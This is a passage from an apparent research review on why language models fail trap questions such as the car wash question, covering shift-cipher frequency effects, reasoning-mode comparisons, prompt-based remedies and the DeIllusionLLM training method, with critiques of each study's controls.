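1. The model answers a trap item wrongly.
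2. The same model gets it right under another condition, such as a hint, a direct question or a new story.
3. The other condition didn't give the model the ability. It only removed something that was getting in the way.
4. Therefore the model had the ability all along, and its wrong answer was a failure of performance.

Controls and repeated runs can establish the first two premises, but people disagree about the third. In its favour, nothing inside the model changes between the two conditions, so the model can't have learned anything permanent from the hint.

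The objection is that a hint poses a different and easier task. To answer the question about copying a key, the model has to suspect that the obvious plan might fail, think of what the shop needs, know that it needs the original key, and change the plan. Asking whether a shop needs the original key does the first two steps for the model. The trap was meant to test whether the model would take those steps by itself. With the hint, a correct answer shows only that the model knows something about key cutting, which nobody doubted.

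When a person says that the ball in the bat-and-ball problem costs 10 cents, then corrects it to 5 cents when asked to check, we call the mistake careless because they were evidently able to solve the problem. It is fair to judge a model the same way if the prompt only asks it to check, because "check your answer" gives no information about the solution. The comparison is less convincing for questions with two options. If you ask "Are you sure?" only after wrong answers, a model can pass by switching to the other option every time.

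The third premise has better support when the model recovers the right answer without any added information. A context-shifted item can provide this evidence because it contains no hint about what to look for. But the new version must be as hard as the old one, or the model may succeed only because the task is easier.

For any single trap, the tester can measure how much help the model needs:

| Added to the key question | What the model still has to do |
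|---|---|
| Nothing | Suspect a problem, identify it, know the fact and change the plan |
| "Check whether the plan could fail." | Identify the problem, know the fact and change the plan |
| "Consider what the shop needs for this job." | Know the fact and change the plan |
| "The shop needs the original key to cut a copy." | Change the plan |

Suppose a model answers correctly only when the last sentence is included, but can state the same fact when asked in a separate conversation. It had the fact and could act on it, but didn't retrieve it without the reminder. A model that still tells you to go straight to the shop when the last sentence is included has a different problem, which more knowledge about keys won't solve.

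Each hint should also be added to the matched control about the hook. Otherwise, a model that becomes more cautious with every hint will look as if it is getting closer to the answer. The FaultyScience scores have this ambiguity. They rose as the prompts became more pointed, which could be because each prompt gave the model more help in finding a fault, made it more willing to report one, or both.

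## Why the wrong heuristic wins, and what reduces the errors

There are several explanations for why a model uses a heuristic where it doesn't apply. Researchers can compare them by trying the change that each predicts will reduce the errors. For example, if a model fails because it answers too quickly, a reasoning mode should help.

A remedy that works is weak evidence about the cause of an error, because different processes inside a model could respond to the same change in the same way. Nearly all the evidence so far is behavioural, meaning that researchers changed the prompt, the training or the settings and looked at the answers.

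### Rare tasks and unlikely answers

A language model learns by predicting the next word in text, mostly from the internet, so it gets far more practice at some tasks than at others. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) predicted in *Embers of Autoregression* that models would therefore be less accurate on rare tasks than on common ones, even when the rare tasks are no harder.

One experiment uses shift ciphers, which replace each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. With a shift of 1, "cab" becomes "dbc". There are 25 possible shifts, and the same method decodes them all.

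The most common cipher shifts in a large sample of web text were 1, 3 and 13. A shift of 1 is the obvious first example, Julius Caesar used 3, and message boards use 13 by convention. GPT-4 then received 100 encoded sentences for each shift, with prompts that named the shift and included an example. It decoded 82% of the sentences with a shift of 1, 76% with a shift of 3, and at least 50% with a shift of 13. It decoded below 3% for every other shift, including 2% for a shift of 2.

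Difficulty can't explain a collapse between shifts of 1 and 3. Frequency explains it well, but not perfectly. GPT-4 did better on shifts of 1 and 3 than on 13, even though 13 was by far the most common shift in the sample. GPT-4's training text may have had a different mix of shifts.

The answer's probability mattered too. On one cipher, GPT-4 decoded 51% of ordinary sentences but only 13% of scrambled ones. Its mistakes could be fluent, as when it was given "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" encoded with a shift of 12 and wrote "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet."

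This could help explain the failures on edited puzzles, where the old answer is familiar text and the right one is not. But a model can fail at a rare task without giving the lure answer. GPT-4 correctly multiplied 328 by 9/5 and added 32, the conversion from Celsius to Fahrenheit, to get 622.4. When asked to multiply 328 by 7/5 and add 31, it answered 457.6 instead of 490.2. In this example, GPT-4 got the unfamiliar task wrong, but not by giving 622.4, the result of the familiar conversion.

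If practice at predicting text causes the problem, training a model to reason should reduce it. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning, does it still show embers of autoregression?*, repeated many of the tests on o1-preview. The model did about as well on the rare tasks as on the common ones. For instance, it scored 100% at joining the first letters of a list of words and 99.9% at joining the second letters. GPT-4 could hardly do the second-letter task at all.

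On a harder sorting task, in which every word began with "i", o1-preview again did better in alphabetical order than in reverse. Its score on the ciphers still ranged from 47% for the least probable sentences to 92% for the most probable. It scored equally on the first-letter and second-letter tasks but used far more tokens on the second-letter one.

The extra training helped a great deal but didn't remove the effect. The evidence comes from a 2024 model, and nobody seems to have published the full set of tests for a current one. The cause is uncertain. McCoy and colleagues suggest that probability may influence each word o1 writes, or its choice between lines of reasoning. OpenAI hid the chain of thought, so the researchers could count its tokens but not read them.

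Another remedy is to put the unfamiliar procedure in the prompt. *Strategy-Induct* (2026) describes a way to generate such instructions automatically. On shift ciphers, the instructions helped most with the less common shifts, as the frequency explanation predicts, possibly because they explained what to do at the end of the alphabet. But GPT-4o did worse with them at a shift of 10. This remedy is less useful for traps, because whoever writes the instructions has to know in advance which procedure the model will overlook.

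### Many small rules

A model might have no general method for a task, only a collection of narrow rules that together usually produce the right answer. *Arithmetic without algorithms* (Nikankin et al., 2025) argues that this is how models do arithmetic, and calls the collection a "bag of heuristics".

Such a collection could add 47 and 38 without carrying a digit. One rule might favour numbers ending in 5, because 7 + 8 = 15, and another might favour numbers between 80 and 90. Only 85 satisfies both, so the model would get the sum right. It would fail on sums for which it had no suitable rule.

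This account covers how a model works out a sum, but most worded traps depend on which sum it chooses. Having a computer do the arithmetic doesn't correct that choice. In Ran and colleagues' test, models still fell for traps like the sliding balls because their programs correctly calculated the wrong formula. Running code should help much more with shift ciphers, where the question already names the method.

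A model could also choose its method by adding up many small influences. The log-probability sweeps for the car wash fit this idea, since the distance and the errand each affected the score. But other processes could produce the same curves, and Li and colleagues claim only to describe how the answer depends on the question, not the circuit that produces it. The arithmetic study can't identify that circuit, because choosing between walking and driving may work differently from addition.

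### Too little deliberation

The fairest way to test whether models fall for traps because they answer too quickly is to run the same model with reasoning mode on and off:

| Test | Model | Correct, mode off | Correct, mode on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edited puzzles in RoR-Bench | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 26.8% | 25.1% |
| Altered puzzles in ReasoningTrap | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 73% | 53% |
| Altered puzzles in ReasoningTrap | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 66% | 66% |
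| Altered puzzles in ReasoningTrap | Qwen3-32B | 68% | 37% |
| Environmental-science traps whose originals the model solved | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 79% | 94% |
| BrainBench, all categories | GPT-5.4 | 70.7% | 74.0% |
| Car wash question, ten runs | Grok-4-1 | 0% | 80% |

Reasoning mode helped most clearly on problems involving formulas outside their valid range, where all four models tested with and without it improved. It didn't help with altered versions of famous puzzles, and sometimes made performance worse. Results were mixed on questions with unstated requirements. Grok-4-1 improved greatly on the car wash question, but the changes on BrainBench's similar questions were too small to interpret.

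These differences may depend on which models were tested as well as on the type of trap. The puzzle results come from models of early 2025, and the environmental-science results come from newer ones. To separate the two effects, someone would have to run one current model both ways on all of these sets.

Counting the models that fail can also exaggerate the evidence. In an informal test described in *The Carwash Test, Part II*, chorrocks found that GPT-5.2, 5.3, 5.4 and 5.5, with thinking disabled, all gave the same wrong answer to the car wash question, down to the phrase "walking is the clear winner". The four identical replies probably have a common origin, so they are closer to one failure than to four.

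The training that gives a model a reasoning mode may also weaken shortcuts before the model starts to reason. *Confidence Without Cause* (2026) tested models on families of related physics problems. A Qwen model was susceptible to shortcuts in 50.0% of the families, compared with 27.1% for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a Qwen model that DeepSeek retrained on chains of thought. The paper measured susceptibility at the end of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning, so a longer chain of thought can't explain the difference.

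More reasoning can even increase errors. *Inverse scaling* is a drop in accuracy when something that normally improves it, such as model size, increases. In earlier work, for example, larger models repeated more falsehoods. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) presents tasks on which accuracy falls when a model reasons longer, and so uses more computation, while answering. The researchers designed the tasks to have this effect, so the results are evidence that it can happen, but not that it is common.

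In ReasoningTrap, cutting Qwen3-32B's reasoning short improved its results on altered problems but worsened them on the originals, while o4-mini did better with longer reasoning. Testers should therefore try several reasoning lengths and include the matched controls each time.

### Attention on the wrong cue

Even with enough time, a model may give too much weight to the wrong part of the question. Li and colleagues tested this by hiding or replacing phrases in the car wash question. When they hid the distance, all seven open-weight models moved towards driving. When they hid the goal of washing the car, the effects were smaller and went in different directions.

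The measured effect of the distance depended on the method. For the six models that preferred walking, the distance had between 1.2 and 38 times as much effect as the goal. The highest figures came from replacements that reversed a phrase's meaning, such as the enormous change from 100 metres to 100 kilometres. The distance therefore seems to have had more influence than the goal, but how much more is unclear.

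This explanation predicts that a model will do better if it has to consider the goal before it answers. Jo tested this in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* with the four-step method known as STAR: describe the situation, the task, the action and the result. Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered the car wash question 20 times under each of six system prompts:

| System prompt | Chose to drive |
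|---|---|
| None | 0 of 20 |
| Role of an expert adviser | 0 of 20 |
| Role and facts about the user | 6 of 20 |
| Role and the four steps | 17 of 20 |
| Role, the four steps and facts about the user | 19 of 20 |
| All of these and further background | 20 of 20 |

One of the facts about the user was that her car was parked in the driveway, so it couldn't already be at the car wash. The model still chose walking in 14 of 20 runs, so ambiguity can't explain most of these errors.

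Jo attributes the improvement to the "task" step. The model described the task in terms of the car, such as getting it to the car wash, in all 17 correct answers, and in terms of the person in the three wrong ones. This fits the idea that writing down the goal makes the requirement explicit. The same pattern would also appear if the model had already settled on driving or walking and described the task to match.

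When the model answered wrongly, Jo asked how the car would get washed if the user walked. Without a system prompt, the model then corrected itself in 19 of 20 cases. With the four steps, it did so in only two of three, which Jo suggests is because a structured argument is harder to abandon. Three cases are far too few to tell, and the follow-up question makes the right answer almost obvious.

In Jo's second study, the same four steps worked every time in a short prompt, but in 0% and 30% of runs inside the long interview-coaching prompt. Jo proposes that the other instructions compete with the steps for the model's attention, and that the instruction to "lead with specifics" makes the model answer before it reasons. The main evidence for the second explanation is the response that began with "Walk" before reasoning correctly.

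That response came from a separate manual test and doesn't seem typical. Jo also checked whether each answer mentioned that the car must be at the car wash. With the user profile that scored 0%, none of the 20 answers did, so in those runs the model apparently didn't go on to reason correctly after answering too soon. With the other profile, seven answers mentioned the requirement and six recommended driving, but only two did both.

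Unlike the short prompt, the long one casts the model as a job candidate and asks for most answers in 30 to 60 words, which leaves little room for four steps. These differences could also matter, but Jo didn't test them separately or measure attention inside the model. Removing only "lead with specifics" would test the explanation about order, and moving the four steps to the end would test whether their position matters.

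### Prompts tested on matched pairs

CORE-100 has the controls Jo's studies lack. Li and colleagues put one of three instructions before the questions: think step by step, list the conditions the goal requires, or break the goal into steps and resources. They tried each instruction on four models, making 12 comparisons, and preregistered the analysis before collecting the data.

The table shows the change in selectivity:

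| Model | Think step by step | List the conditions | Break down the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | +0.009 | −0.019 | −0.056 |
| GPT-5.4 | +0.001 | −0.044 | −0.014 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −0.013 | +0.027 | +0.010 |
| DeepSeek R1 | +0.004 | −0.010 | +0.041 |

Only the last result, a gain of 0.041 for DeepSeek R1, remained significant after correcting for 12 comparisons. Half of the changes were negative.

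Li and colleagues separately analysed a fourth instruction, to imagine that the most obvious resource or place was unavailable. It made DeepSeek R1 much worse. The model chose the cautious option about as often as before when the requirement held, but 31 points more often when it didn't, which a test without controls would have missed.

These results seem to contradict Jo's, since breaking down the goal is close to the "task" step. CORE-100's answer format may partly explain this, because a model that doesn't reason beforehand can only follow the instruction after giving its answer letter. Jo blames the same order for the long prompt's failures.

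GPT-5.4's results fit this suspicion. It had got about 59 of 700 answers wrong when the requirement held, all in scenarios where an object had to be present. Listing the conditions ought to help in those scenarios, but all four instructions corrected only about three of the 59 errors. Li and colleagues describe the model as near its ceiling, which is true of its overall score but not of the presence scenarios.

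DeepSeek R1, which always reasons before answering, was the only model that improved significantly. But GPT-OSS-120B is also a reasoning model, and the same instruction seems to have made it worse, so the format can't fully explain the results. Rerunning the test with the letter on the last line would help settle the question.

In HOB, where models could write freely, an instruction to list the conditions raised the share of questions that GPT-5.4 got right in all ten runs from 71.8% to 82.4% when the requirement held, and from 58.9% to 70.9% when it didn't. A general shift towards caution would have improved only the score when the requirement held. Llama 4 Scout's score fell from 66.9% to 57.0% when the requirement held, but rose from 28.4% to 58.2% when it didn't. Gemini 3.1 Pro's scores hardly changed.

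Stating the requirement worked better. It raised accuracy on the trap items by 16 points for Llama 4 Scout, 12 for GPT-OSS-120B and 11 for Qwen3-32B, compared with an irrelevant sentence of the same length. The other models gained at most 7 points, mostly because they had missed fewer requirements to begin with. Every model got at least 95% right when the requirement was stated.

These models could therefore usually act on a requirement once it was stated, but had difficulty identifying it themselves. This also helps explain why the facts about the user helped so little in Jo's first study. A model given the fact that the car is in the driveway still has to work out that the car must move.

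Stating the requirement has limited use as a remedy, though, because a user who knows what the model will overlook hardly needs its advice. More general warnings help less. In RoR-Bench, an instruction to take every problem literally closed only 5 points of a 52-point gap.

### Answering before checking

Models often recognise a faulty question when asked to check it, but answer it anyway when asked for an answer. Ahn and colleagues argue that ordinary text generation never makes the model decide whether to check the question or answer it. Their remedy, DeIllusionLLM, trains a model to write a marker for "check" or "answer" before anything else.

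The researchers made the training examples from Qwen2.5-72B's own output, a method called self-distillation. They gave the model each training question twice, once to answer and once to check for faults. They then put the matching marker in front of each response and trained the model on both kinds of response.

In ordinary training, the marker would count for very little because it is one token among perhaps hundreds. Ahn and colleagues therefore gave it a separate term in the loss, the measure of error that training reduces:

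loss = marker loss + (1/N) × (sum of the losses on the N tokens that follow)

The marker now counts as much as the average of the response after it. The researchers also gave the "answer" examples 0.6 times the weight of the "check" examples.

After training on its own responses, Qwen recognised 67.8% of the faulty questions in FaultyScience under an ordinary prompt, up from 10.8%. A version trained on GPT-4's responses instead reached only 42.7%. The untrained model recognised 95.0% when asked to check.

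Scores on two other tests changed little after self-distillation. On 187 cause-and-effect questions from a collection called BBH, the model scored 42.8% before training and 41.7% after. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, it scored 34.2% before and 33.9% after. These results are weak evidence for Ahn and colleagues' conclusion that the training preserves general reasoning. The BBH questions have two possible answers and the GPQA questions four, so guessing would score about 50% and 25%. The model started below chance on BBH and only slightly above it on GPQA, so neither test could show much loss of ability.

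The training may not teach the model *when* to check, either. All the training questions came from the faulty set, and each appears with both markers, so the examples don't link either marker to a particular kind of question. With the weights of 1 and 0.6, the model minimizes the loss on the markers by choosing "check" with a probability of 1/(1 + 0.6), or 62.5%, for every question.

The version trained on GPT-4's responses chose "check" more often for the faulty questions in FaultyScience than for the sound ones in BBH and GPQA. It may have some ability to tell them apart, or it may be reacting to the format, since about 90% of FaultyScience is open-ended and the other two sets are multiple choice. Sound open-ended science questions would be a better control.

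The marker also doesn't fully determine what the model does next. On a quarter of the faulty questions, the model wrote the "answer" marker and then pointed out a fault. These cases make up about a third of the responses that gave a diagnosis. The training clearly changed the model's behaviour, but these results give little support to the idea that it works by making the model decide first.

The model also failed to answer about one in eight of the BBH questions, which were sound, and reported on their validity instead. The experiments don't test the simplest alternative, which is to run the checking prompt before every question and answer only those that pass. That needs no training, and trying it on both faulty and sound questions would show how much the special training adds.
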